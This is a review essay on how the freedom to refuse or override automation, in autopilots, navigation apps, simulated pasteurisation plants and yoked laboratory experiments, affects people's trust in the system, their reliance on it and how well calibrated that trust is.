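# How the ability to refuse or override an automated system affects trust in human-machine teams

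## Trust, reliance and the kinds of control a user can have

Many people now work with automated systems. Pilots fly with autopilots, doctors prescribe through software that checks the dose, and programmers edit code written by AI agents. Researchers call these pairings human-machine teams. In some teams, the person decides when to use the system and can overrule it, while in others an employer or designer has already decided when it is used and whether the person can overrule it. Researchers in human factors, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with equipment, were studying how this control affects trust long before the current wave of AI.

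How the ability to refuse or override a system affects trust depends a good deal on what researchers measure. A person may speak well of a system but seldom use it, or complain about it but use it all day. Neither their opinion nor how often they use the system shows whether they use it at the right moments.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

A widely used definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on research into trust between people as well as trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude and reliance,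 which means letting the system do the task or make the decision, is a behaviour. An operator can therefore trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. Other writers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as the act of depending on someone. Lee and See object that these definitions confuse the effect of trust with the effects of other things that influence behaviour, such as workload and confidence in one's own skill.

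Suppose a driver uses a navigation app to get to the station in time for a train. Her trust is her attitude towards the app, roughly how far she expects it to get her there on time. Her reliance is what she does, such as letting the app pick the route without looking at a map. She delegates when she gives the app that job on her own initiative. She complies when she acts on a prompt or recommendation from the app, such as a detour it proposes to avoid a jam.

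In research on alarms, "compliance" and "reliance" have narrower meanings. Compliance is acting when the system signals a hazard, and reliance is holding back while the system indicates that all is normal. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) uses "dependence" for the broader behaviour to avoid confusion with this narrower sense of "reliance".

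Calibration is how well a person's trust in a system, or reliance on it, matches the system's actual reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add resolution, which is how much a person's trust varies with differences in the automation's capability, and specificity, which is how far trust is tied to a particular function or moment. These matter because trust can be right on average but wrong in most situations. A driver who trusts her navigation app moderately everywhere may trust it too little on the motorway, where its traffic data are good, and too much in the old town, where its map is out of date.

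Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for the errors that follow. They define use as the "voluntary activation or disengagement" of automation by its operators, so the definition itself includes choice. Misuse is overreliance, as when the driver follows the app past a warning sign and onto a closed road. Disuse is neglect, as when she ignores a correct warning and sits in the jam. Parasuraman and Riley find that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. They use "automation abuse" for a fault of designers and managers, who automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. An example would be a delivery firm that required its drivers to follow the app's route, even through the old town.

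Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Writers on language models use newer terms for the same errors. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) equate misuse with overreliance and disuse with underreliance, and treat overreliance strictly as a behavior. A programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole in it has overrelied on the tool, whether or not she says she trusts it.

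### How loosely attitude and behaviour hang together

Holland and colleagues had 80 people judge online whether pictures contained more blue or orange squares, which was hard because the ratio was 51 to 49. Participants gave an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and could then switch. For half of them the aid improved from 50% to 100% correct over 300 trials, and for the other half it declined from 100% to 50%. Participants rated their trust every ten trials, and these ratings did not change with the aid's reliability in either group. But when the aid disagreed with them, people in the improving group switched to its answer more often as the trials went on, and people in the declining group did so less often. The effect was modest, since the two trends differed significantly from each other but neither was significant alone. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked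 the feedback they needed to judge their own performance, which would also help explain why their trust ratings stayed flat.

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tested 40 people in a simulated car that drove itself on a motorway but let them take over. In one drive it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly within its lane, and half of the drivers' pay seemed to depend on how well the drive went. They reported less trust than in an easy drive, took manual control more often and monitored more. Trust and behaviour changed together, but the risky drive combined bad weather with worse steering, so it is unclear which the drivers were reacting to. When the car failed outright and veered into the next lane, monitoring rose as the fault began and dropped as soon as it ended. Trust also fell at once but took longer to recover.

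Part of the gap comes from how good people think they are at the job themselves. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe a model by Gao and Lee that makes this explicit. Leaving out random noise, it has two parts:

T(n) = (1 − s) T(n − 1) + s B(n)

P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

Trust at step n, T(n), is a weighted average of previous trust and the person's current belief B(n) about what the automation can do. The weight s sets how fast trust responds to new evidence. Self-confidence, SC(n), follows a rule of the same form, and P(n) is the preference for automation over manual control. A person with high trust will still prefer manual control if her self-confidence is higher. Lee and See report a navigation study consistent with this, in which system errors reduced trust and reliance more for drivers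 in a familiar city than for drivers in an unfamiliar one.

### The kinds of control

"Being able to override" can refer to different powers. The broadest is choosing whether to use the system at all. Use is voluntary when the person starts it or could have declined it without penalty. It is imposed when the system, the designer or the employer starts it and the person cannot decline. Having to justify every refusal to a manager can be a penalty, leaving a worker with less freedom than the written rules allow. Perceived autonomy, the feeling that one's actions are one's own choice, can differ from whether use is actually voluntary or imposed.

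A user can have the narrower powers without that first one. A delivery driver may have no say in whether the app runs but still be free to ignore a particular turn. Refusal means declining the system's suggestion, or its offer to take over, before it acts. Adjusting means modifying the output rather than rejecting it, as when the driver drags the proposed route away from the old town. Override means replacing, stopping or reversing what the system has decided or is already doing. Switching the system off ends its part in the task, including anything it was doing well.

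*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, sets out a ten-level scale of automation that engineers still use to classify how humans and computers share control. At level 1 the human makes the decision. At levels 2 to 4 the computer goes from offering options to recommending one, and the human remains free to do something else. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the human approves. At level 6 it announces its choice and carries it out unless the human stops it in time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, then always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and at its own discretion at level 9. At level 10 it runs the whole job without regard to the human.

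| Kind of control | With a navigation app or a self-driving car | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whether to use the system | Setting off with the app closed | Decides between level 1 and any higher level |
| Refusing one suggestion | Staying on the motorway when the app proposes a detour | Levels 2 to 5 |
| Adjusting an output | Dragging the route to avoid the old town | Roughly levels 2 to 4 |
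| Overriding an action under way | Taking the wheel during a lane change | Level 6, or higher if the person notices and has the means |
| Switching the system off | Closing the app halfway | A return to level 1 |

Sheridan and Verplank's levels fit these kinds of control imperfectly. They rank systems by how much the computer does, with no separate level for a user who edits an output. Some designs also withhold a power that the level seems to allow. Airbus, for example, has its flight computers enforce certain limits even when the pilot tries to exceed them, an approach that Young, Stanton and Harris call "hard protection" in *Driving automation*.

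### Approval and veto

The human can prevent the action at both level 5 and level 6, but the levels differ in what happens if the human does nothing. If a ringing phone distracts the driver from responding to a proposed lane change, a level 5 car stays in its lane and a level 6 car changes lanes.

Military writers call the two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from a NATO-accredited centre for the study of air power, recommends consent on the ground that it keeps the operator actively engaged. It exempts situations with almost no time to decide, and this matters because a veto is also hardest to use in those situations. ARI, a US policy group, cites the Patriot air defence battery that shot down a British Tornado jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The operator had less than ten seconds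 between detection of the target and impact. Lack of time was probably not the only cause. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* attributes that incident and the shooting down of a US Navy F-18 to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Hawley led the US Army's internal work on operator vigilance after the two incidents.

Consent also has a weakness, because operators tend to supervise automation in whatever way takes the least mental effort, as JAPCC also notes. If an operator approves every request by reflex, a level 5 system in effect runs at a much higher level of automation, even though its software hasn't changed.

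### When overriding helps

Whether an override power improves results is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a machine gives the right output in a share p of cases. The person overrides a share a of the correct outputs and a share b of the wrong ones. When she overrides a wrong output, she puts things right with probability r. Assume also that overriding a correct output always spoils it. The accuracy of the team is then

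p(1 − a) + (1 − p)br

The first term counts the correct outputs she left alone, and the second counts the errors she corrected. The machine alone scores p, so overriding helps only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, which means (1 − p)br must be greater than pa.

Suppose a person overrides 5% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones, and always repairs the wrong outputs she overrides, so that a = 0.05, b = 0.4 and r = 1. If the machine is right 90% of the time, then in a thousand cases she spoils 45 of the 900 correct outputs and repairs 40 of the 100 wrong ones. The team is right 89.5% of the time, slightly less often than the machine alone. If the machine is right 70% of the time, she spoils 35 of the 700 correct outputs and repairs 120 of the 300 wrong ones, and the team is right 78.5% of the time. She is equally good at spotting errors in both cases, but with the better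 machine she has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil.

The condition can be rearranged as br/a > p/(1 − p). Her ratio is 8, so her overrides help when the machine is right less than about 89% of the time. At p = 0.9 she would need a ratio above 9. At p = 0.99 she would need one above 99, which is impossible for anyone who overrides 2% or more of correct outputs. Someone who overrides at random has a equal to b, so their overrides do harm whenever the machine is right more than half the time. If her repair rate r fell to 0.5, her overrides would help only when p is below 0.8. The repair rate is automatically 1 when there are only two possible answers, such as blue or orange, but few jobs offer only two.

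The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but often they are not. If an error the machine would have made is k times as harmful as an error the person introduces, overriding reduces the total harm when k(1 − p)br exceeds pa. At p = 0.9 in the example above, this is true for any k over 1.125. Overriding can therefore be worthwhile even if it slightly lowers accuracy, provided the machine's errors are sufficiently more harmful than the person's.

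The value of b also depends on the situation, not only on the person. Lee and See review experiments in which people with several other tasks missed failures of highly reliable automation, whereas people whose only task was to monitor it caught almost all of them. So b may fall as p rises, which would make the power to override weakest where errors are already rare. In one flight simulation they review, participants detected failures substantially better after the system made them do a monitoring task manually for ten minutes.

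Deciding whether to refuse the system altogether requires a different comparison, between p and the accuracy the person would reach alone. People's reluctance to use an algorithm that would outperform them is called algorithm aversion.

### Two expectations about the freedom to refuse

The freedom to decline may be expected to improve the calibration of trust, because a person can use the system where it does well and her own judgement where it does not, and compare the two. The feedback loop that Lee and See describe gives this some support, since trust grows mainly through watching automation perform. But the same loop can also hinder calibration, because people who distrust a system tend not to use it and then learn little about what it can do. A small difference in initial trust may therefore lead one operator to full automation and another to full manual control. How serious this problem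 is depends on the kind of control. A driver who refuses one detour can still see what the app proposes next, but an operator who takes over a pump from an automatic controller no longer sees how the controller would have run it.

The rival expectation is that being able to refuse a system may make people accept it more readily and say they trust it more, without making them any better at judging when to rely on it.

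Better calibration means a higher ratio of b to a, while greater acceptance alone lowers both by the same proportion. If both are halved in the example, to a = 0.025 and b = 0.2, the team's accuracy rises from 0.895 to 0.8975 with the 90% machine but falls from 0.785 to 0.7425 with the 70% machine. A researcher who tests only a very accurate machine could therefore attribute the team's improvement to better judgement when people were only overriding the machine less often.

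## Plant simulations in which operators choose when to use automation

Some of the earliest experiments on trust in automation used simulated pasteurisation plants. The operators, mostly students, could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, switching whenever they liked. Researchers repeatedly asked the operators how much they trusted the controllers and recorded how much they used them.

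### How trust fell and recovered

John Lee and Neville Moray published the best-known of these experiments in 1992. As Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

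Trust was also slow to recover after a fault. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that a fault affected trust over several trials, whether it was brief or lasting. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, reviews the same experiments and adds that trust was lowest when a fault first appeared. Trust then partly recovered even if the fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level.

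Lee and Moray described these changes with a time-series model, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues set out as follows:

T(t) = φ₁T(t − 1) + A₁[P(t) + φ₂P(t − 1)] + A₂[F(t) + φ₃F(t − 1)] + a(t)

In this model, trust depends on trust in the previous trial, how well the plant is running and whether a fault has just occurred. T(t) is trust on trial t, P is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input, and F is the occurrence of a fault. A₁ and A₂ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust, and A₂ is negative because faults lower trust. The φ terms set how much the previous trial still counts, and a(t) is random noise.

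As an invented example, let φ₁ be 0.7, let φ₂ and φ₃ be zero, and let good performance add 2.4 points per trial. Trust then settles at 8, because 0.7 × 8 + 2.4 = 8. If a fault lasts one trial and takes off 1.5 points, trust falls to 6.5 on that trial and rises to 6.95, 7.27 and 7.49 on the next three. If the fault continues and performance stays the same, trust keeps falling towards 3. With these numbers, trust could recover during a lasting fault only if performance improved, for instance because the operator had learned to work around the fault.

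Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that nothing in the model explains why trust should be a simple sum of these terms. The model also needs performance and fault measures specific to this plant, which makes it hard to apply elsewhere.

### What operators trusted, and how much they used it

In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) used a similar plant and found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust. When operators distrusted one function of a component, they also came to distrust its other functions, but not independent components.

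Jieun Lee repeated their experiment twice with a newly programmed plant. Raw milk flowed from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius went to the output vat, hotter milk went to waste, and cooler milk returned to the start. Operators controlled the heater by hand, but they could either type in a pump rate or let an automatic controller match it to the incoming flow. In some plants the pump ran 10% faster than requested, and in others its rate varied at random. The display could be wrong in the same two ways, which gave nine combinations of accurate and faulty pumps and displays.

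In the first replication, operators gave the pump an average trust rating of 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 75 when it varied at random. Errors in the pump had no clear effect on overall trust, but they did affect output. Operators scored 90.8% when the pump ran steadily too fast, against 95.1% when it varied at random. Trust was poorly calibrated, since the errors that reduced milk output the most were not the ones that reduced trust the most. The second replication showed a similar mismatch. Poor calibration may have been hard to avoid, because some operators could not tell the errors apart.

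The three experiments differ widely in how much operators used the automatic pump.

| Experiment | Operators | Time with the pump on automatic | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muir and Moray | 6 male engineering students | 11.7% | 97.3% |
| Jieun Lee, first replication | 12 male students, 3 excluded from the analysis | 63.9% | 93.6% |
| Jieun Lee, second replication | 6 female and 6 male engineering students, 2 excluded | 26.9% | 87.5% |

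Jieun Lee suggests that people had become more used to automation between the 1980s and 2018, and that the manual task may have undermined the newer operators' confidence. Greater familiarity with automation fits the second replication less well, because those operators were also recent students and used the automatic pump only about a quarter of the time. Muir and Moray also paid a bonus, but Jieun Lee did not. With six to ten operators per experiment, a few people's habits could account for much of the difference.

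Individual operators also differed more than the averages show. In the first replication, three of the nine operators used only manual control and three used only the automatic pump. Average use of the automatic pump stayed between 60% and 68% in all nine plants, so operators barely adjusted their use to the faults they met. They may not have thought it worthwhile to switch to manual, since an inaccurate pump could also disrupt manual control.

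### Trust minus self-confidence

In his second experiment, John Lee examined why operators who trusted the same controller used it so differently. He found that their choices were related to both trust and self-confidence, which Gao and Lee later compared in their model. A time-series model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. A third experiment with different faults showed the same pattern, and the individual biases corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation.

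A model of this kind can be sketched in one line:

U(t) = φU(t − 1) + A[T(t) − SC(t)] + b + a(t)

U is the percentage of time the operator uses automation, SC is self-confidence and b is individual bias. The first term represents habit, since people who used automation on the last trial tend to use it again.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that φ is 0.5, A is 10 and b is 20. An operator who rates her trust at 7 and her self-confidence at 5 settles at 80% automatic use. If a fault lowers her trust to 4 and it stays there, her use falls to 50% on the next trial, then to 35%, and eventually to 20%. A colleague with the same initial ratings but a bias of zero would settle at 40%, so two people with the same trust and self-confidence can use a machine very differently. The bias term also helps the model fit the data, so the high percentages do not measure the effect of trust and self-confidence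 alone.

Jieun Lee's second replication gives the idea weaker support. Operators ran the pump automatically 31% of the time when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and 25% of the time when their self-confidence exceeded their trust. When the two ratings were equal, they did so 18% of the time. Under the model, this figure should fall between the other two, but only eight of the 90 cases were in this group. The correlation between trust alone and automatic use was 0.31 in the first replication and close to zero in the second.

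Trust and self-confidence may not be independent. In Jieun Lee's second replication they rose together, with a correlation of 0.63 during training. An operator who learns how the plant works may come to trust both the pump and herself more, and so have no new reason to prefer one over the other.

The model describes what people do, which may not be what they should do. Someone who overrates her own skill will reject a controller that is better than she is. Lee and Moray (1992) observed something similar in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, where operators were free to choose between manual and automatic control. They switched to manual when faults made automatic control impossible. But very few switched to automatic when disturbances made manual control difficult, and operators kept control even when this led to a catastrophic failure.

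Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which operators could hand the plant's pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more closely related to delegation when operators thought they were dealing with a machine. One explanation is that they felt wholly responsible for what a machine did but felt they shared responsibility with a human partner.

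### What people learn when they can decline

In Jieun Lee's first replication, three operators used only manual control. All three had practised with the automatic pump in training, but they did not see how it would have handled the later faults.

Such gaps in experience can make distrust persist even when an operator reasons sensibly from what she sees. Suppose she makes the right adjustment 70% of the time and the controller does so 80% of the time. She tries the controller five times and stops using it if it fails twice or more. She has about a 26% chance of abandoning a controller that is better than she is, and nothing then corrects her mistake. If a bad controller happens to do well in its first five attempts, she keeps using it and may discover that it is bad. Free choice therefore corrects overtrust more readily than distrust, at least when failures are common enough to notice.

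The same thing can happen with advice that people merely ignore. *Most people don't trust automation*, a researcher's account on a Dalhousie University blog, suggests that people who had dismissed a faulty aid checked it less and less, so they didn't notice when it improved.

John Lee's fourth experiment found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. A distrustful operator may therefore still learn a good deal about a controller, as long as it is running.

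One way around the problem is to require everyone to use the automation before offering a choice. De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis did this in a 2003 route-planning experiment that Martindale and Carpuat (2018) describe in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, a paper on trust in machine translation. Participants planned ten routes manually and ten automatically, then chose between the two methods for the last six. They bet credits on the quality of each route, and the credits affected their pay. Even after using both methods, they preferred to plan manually, other things being equal. When the automated planner made more errors, they reported less trust in it, bet less on it and chose it less often.

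### Accepting or rejecting a wrong suggestion

A person who refuses a single suggestion may still find out whether it was right, but refusing can reduce how much trust she loses if it was wrong. *How users adjust trust in automation* (Yang, Wickens and Hölttä-Otto, 2016), which Martindale and Carpuat cite, reports an experiment in which trust fell much more when people accepted a wrong suggestion than when they rejected one. It concludes that people partly "forgive" bad advice if the final result is unharmed.

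Yang, Schemanske and Searle tested this again with 75 people. Participants looked at 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they chose which of two pictures they had seen before. On each trial they made a first choice, saw a suggestion from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

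When people started with the right answer and switched to the aid's wrong one, their trust in the aid fell by 5.0 points on average. When they kept their right answer, it fell by 3.7 points. The difference was statistically significant but modest. Good advice had a smaller effect. When people's first answer was wrong and the aid's was right, trust rose by 1.9 points if they took the advice and by 1.6 if they ignored it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

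People who can reject advice may therefore keep more of their trust in a fallible aid, provided they reject the advice when it is wrong. It is less clear that rejection itself protects trust. With only two possible answers, anyone who accepts a wrong suggestion also gets the question wrong, so the experiment cannot separate regret at having followed the aid from disappointment at the result. People also chose when to accept suggestions, and may have accepted them mainly on pictures they were unsure about.

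By the end, average trust was 57 in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. People who could refuse every suggestion thus ended up trusting the more accurate aids more. The ratings are not estimates of accuracy, so their closeness to the true percentages means little.

### Aids that are always present

In the plant simulations, operators decided whether a controller ran. Many other systems, such as a warning light or the aid in the picture experiment, are present whether or not the person wants them. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, calls these static automation, as opposed to dynamic automation, which someone, usually the operator, turns on and off. Patton's review finds that trust, accuracy, task difficulty and previous experience all affect how much people depend on static automation, but that trust and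 dependence are not strongly correlated. The evidence that use follows trust minus self-confidence comes mainly from dynamic systems.

Patton ran three experiments with automation that people could choose to use. In a simulated warehouse, people used it more when their trust was high and their self-confidence low. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it did not change their self-confidence either. In a second task, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In the third experiment, use depended on how demanding the work felt and on changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence. Lee and Moray's explanation still holds in newer tasks, but it leaves out workload, which can lead people to hand over a job whatever they think of the machine.

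All the operators in the plant experiments could choose when to use the automation, so the results cannot show the effect of having that choice. The link between trust and use is also ambiguous, because people may switch a controller on because they trust it, or may come to trust it because they depend on it. Patton reports that Sheridan suggested the second possibility in 1989. To isolate the effect of choice, researchers have to compare people who choose their automation with others who are given the same automation without a choice.

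## Laboratory comparisons of chosen and imposed automation

Researchers cannot isolate the effect of choice just by giving some people control of their automation and denying it to others, because the two groups will also use different amounts of automation at different times. One participant may switch on an autopilot when she is busy or tired, while another's runs on a timer. If the first participant flies better, the reason could be her freedom to choose, how much automation she used or when she used it.

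Even when nobody chooses the level of automation, it can change more often in one group than in another. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, compared two groups whose automation changed its own level, based on the person's performance in one group and on elapsed time in the other. The groups performed about equally well, but the performance-based group had significantly more changes of level. Ruff and colleagues therefore recommended a follow-up study with a yoked design, which would match the changes across groups.

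In a yoked design, the researcher records when one participant has the automation on and gives the same schedule to a partner who cannot change it. If the first participant turns on the autopilot after two minutes and again after seven, the partner's comes on at those times too.

Yoking still leaves several differences between the two people. The chooser knows when the automation will come on, and she can call for it when she is struggling. Her partner gets it without warning, at times that suited the chooser. Both differences should favour the chooser, but only she has to decide when to use the automation. If choosers still do worse than their partners, the effort of deciding is a likely reason.

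### Automation at the press of a button

*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, a NASA report by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, describes two experiments that used yoked pairs. Each experiment had 40 students, and the analysis covers 36 of them because four could not do the tasks adequately.

The students did several tasks at once, modelled on a pilot's work. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on a set of cross hairs, and they turned pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons. They also watched four gauges that an automatic system usually corrected, and had ten seconds to press a key when it failed. After each of three 15-minute trials, they had to recall the readings on some other displays.

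Only the joystick tracking task could switch between manual and automatic. In the second experiment, half of the students could press the space bar when they felt their performance slipping, and the computer then did the tracking for ten seconds. They could do this as often as they liked. For each of the other students, the computer took over at the times chosen by a student in the first group.

In the first experiment, the students had no button for changing the tracking task's mode. All of them wore electrodes on their scalps. For half of them, a computer changed the mode according to how engaged they seemed, which it estimated from the ratio of faster to slower brain waves. Each of the other students was paired with one from this group and got the same schedule of changes, regardless of their own brain activity.

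| Group | Tracking error | Fuel error | Gauge failures detected | Readings recalled | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity controlled the automation | 29.8 | 159.8 | 87% | 68% | 58.6 |
| Partners of that group | 28.1 | 146.3 | 77% | 61% | 63.3 |
| Button controlled the automation | 33.6 | 182.8 | 89% | 64% | 73.5 |
| Partners of that group | 27.2 | 127.7 | 82% | 71% | 60.5 |

Students with the button had a fuel error 43% higher than their partners' and rated their workload 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant, but those in tracking, gauge monitoring and recall were not. In the first experiment, the two groups did not differ significantly in workload or in any of the three main tasks, so it may not have mattered much whether the automation came at a moment that suited the person.

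Bailey and colleagues attribute the result to limited attention. A student with a button had to monitor her own performance and judge whether she needed help, in addition to her other tasks. The workload ratings fit this explanation, since the three groups without a button gave averages between 59 and 63. The comparison across experiments is less reliable than the one within yoked pairs because the experiments took place separately. *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (2006), the journal version, also reports that the brain-controlled group knew the gauge readings better than the button group did, but that difference was not significant in the NASA report.

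The effort of pressing the button can hardly explain the extra workload. Most students who had the button used automatic tracking only about 7% of the time, although a few reached 40%. In a 15-minute trial, 7% is 63 seconds, or about six presses. If the button made the work harder, it was probably because students had to keep considering whether to press it. The low use also limits what the experiment can show, since most of the students and their partners steered by hand nearly all the time.

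Students who pressed the button more often tracked worse and reported a higher workload, which Bailey and colleagues take as further evidence that the button was distracting. But students had been told to press it when their tracking slipped, so poor trackers would have pressed more often even if the button did no harm. The analysis also appears to count each of the 18 students three times, once per trial, although they rated their workload only once, which would make the link with workload look more certain than it is.

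Bailey and colleagues did not measure trust in the tracking automation or self-confidence. All participants completed a questionnaire about complacency potential, which covers attitudes to everyday automated devices that may lead a person to monitor them too little. Because they completed it before the experiment began, it cannot show how having the button affected their trust.

### Automation that the computer suggests

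A computer can also detect when a person needs help and let her decide whether to accept it. In Clamann's (2003) master's thesis, *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, supervised by David Kaber, 40 novices directed simulated air traffic while monitoring a gauge. The computer used their performance on the gauge to estimate how busy they were, then either suggested or imposed changes in how it shared the air traffic task with them. Everyone who had automation worked with both suggested and imposed changes, in separate trials.

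In Clamann's experiment, people directed traffic better while the automation was running if the computer had suggested it than if the computer had imposed it. Clamann had expected suggestions to hurt performance when the automation took over demanding mental work, such as analysing information or making decisions, because people would have to stop and consider each one. There was no evidence that the effect depended on the kind of work the automation did, but with 40 people spread over four kinds of automation and a control group, only a large difference between the kinds would have been likely to show up.

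The better performance may not mean that people did better overall. Someone who can decline a suggestion will tend to accept when automation suits the situation, so the two rules lead to automation in different situations. Suppose the computer is set to step in ten times. Automation suits the traffic on six of those occasions, and the person scores 80 with it. On the other four, she scores 60 with it. If the computer imposes automation every time, her average under automation is 72. If she can decline and turns down the four unsuitable offers, it is 80. Whether her overall score improves depends on how well she does by hand on those four occasions.

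Clamann set out to study performance and workload, and the thesis does not address whether people trusted the computer more when they could decline.

### Choice after hours of training

The students with the button had 20 minutes of practice and then worked for 45 minutes. In a series of experiments on simulated process control, a more complex job, people trained for three or four hours and then worked in test sessions of up to four hours.

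In one of these experiments, 36 participants managed a plant both in quiet and in loud noise. Some set the level of automation themselves (adaptable automation). For others, the system changed the level (adaptive automation), in response either to events in the plant or to the operator's performance. None of the three arrangements clearly led to better performance. People who set the level themselves managed the plant more actively and reported more self-confidence than people in either adaptive group. Workload, fatigue and anxiety were highest when the automation responded to the operator's performance, perhaps because each change was a sign that the operator was doing badly.

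The rise in self-confidence could reduce how much people use automation. Gao and Lee's model subtracts self-confidence from trust, so it predicts less use if choosing raises people's self-confidence but not their trust in the machine.

A second experiment gave all 60 participants a choice but varied how they made it. Some could change the level of automation freely, some received prompts, and some had to make a choice. All three arrangements reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose higher levels of automation when it was noisy. The forced choice, which still let people decline automation, had marginal advantages over the other two. Fixed moments for deciding may relieve people of the burden of constantly wondering whether to change the level, but a marginal advantage is only weak support for that idea.

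Trust was not among the main findings of either experiment.

### Whether deciding is a task in itself

Researchers have long disagreed about whether the level of automation should be changed by the operator (adaptable automation) or by the system (adaptive automation). *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025) describes how one of them, Gloria Calhoun, seems to have changed her emphasis. In 2012 she and her co-authors suggested that adaptive automation might work best, because giving operators control can add to their workload. Ten years later she argued for leaving control with the operator. She also found that publications on adaptive automation outnumbered those on adaptable automation by about ten to one.

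The argument about workload can be put as a simple inequality. Choosing improves performance if

n(g − s) > C

where n is the number of times a person uses the automation, g is the average gain from picking the moment herself, s is the effort of switching, and C is the cost of watching for the right moment throughout the session. For Bailey and colleagues' students, n was small. The gain g was probably small too, since each use lasted only ten seconds. But they bore the cost C for the full 45 minutes.

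The usual reply is that the participants were new to the system. With practice, they should need less attention to judge when they want help, so C should fall.

*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* gives this reply some support. In the experiment, 27 people each assembled four gearboxes with a robot arm. For ten people, the robot ran at a constant speed. For six, it slowed down automatically as they approached. The other eleven could set its speed with three buttons. On average across the four gearboxes, people with the buttons found the task significantly more demanding than people whose robot ran at a constant speed. But the gap shrank from 1.1 points on the first gearbox to 0.3 on the last. People changed the speed only about once on average, so they may have had little left to decide by the end.

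Experienced pilots also seem to find imposed automation more tiring. In *On the Process of Automation Transition in Multitask Human-Machine System* (Hancock, 2007), 32 pilots did tracking, monitoring and fuel tasks much like the students'. The tracking could become automatic in four ways, ranging from a switch initiated by the pilot to one initiated by the system. Pilots reported more fatigue, and found the combined tasks more demanding, when the system initiated the switch. Pilots have spent years learning to divide their attention, as have the US Army aviators in a 2026 report on voluntary and forced handovers.

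Hancock's results on performance were less clear. In a companion study, *The Effects of Automation Invocation Procedure and Dynamic Display Relocation on Performance* (2007), professional pilots tracked better when the system started automation of the fuel task than when they started it themselves. When tracking was automated instead, their fuel management varied less if they had started the automation. Hancock concludes that the operator should normally start automation unless incapacitated, but only the fuel-management result supports this.

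In *Adaptable automation for a more human-centered work design*, Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024) ran the same online experiment with 93 novices and 126 air traffic controllers. Some participants had automation that only analysed information, some had automation that also supported decisions, and some could switch between the two. Being able to switch gave people a greater sense of autonomy without harming performance or raising workload. The results were similar for novices and controllers, so inexperience cannot fully explain them.

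The design of the choice may matter more than the user's experience. Rieth and colleagues' participants could pick a setting and leave it alone, and they rarely switched, whereas the students with the button had to renew their decision every ten seconds to stay on automatic. Bailey and colleagues doubted that ten seconds was the right length and suggested letting operators decide how long the automation should run. Deciding seems to take effort, but how much depends on how often operators have to decide. A yoked experiment with trained operators and longer periods of automation would be a better test of that effort.

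### Effects on trust and calibration

The gearbox experiment is one of the few such comparisons that measured trust in the machine. Participants rated their trust before working with the robot and again after the fourth gearbox. Trust rose overall but stayed about the same among people who could set the robot's speed, and the three groups did not differ significantly. People who could set the speed reported more autonomy than those whose robot ran at a constant speed, so they noticed that they had some control. However, the experiment had too few participants to reliably detect a moderate effect on trust.

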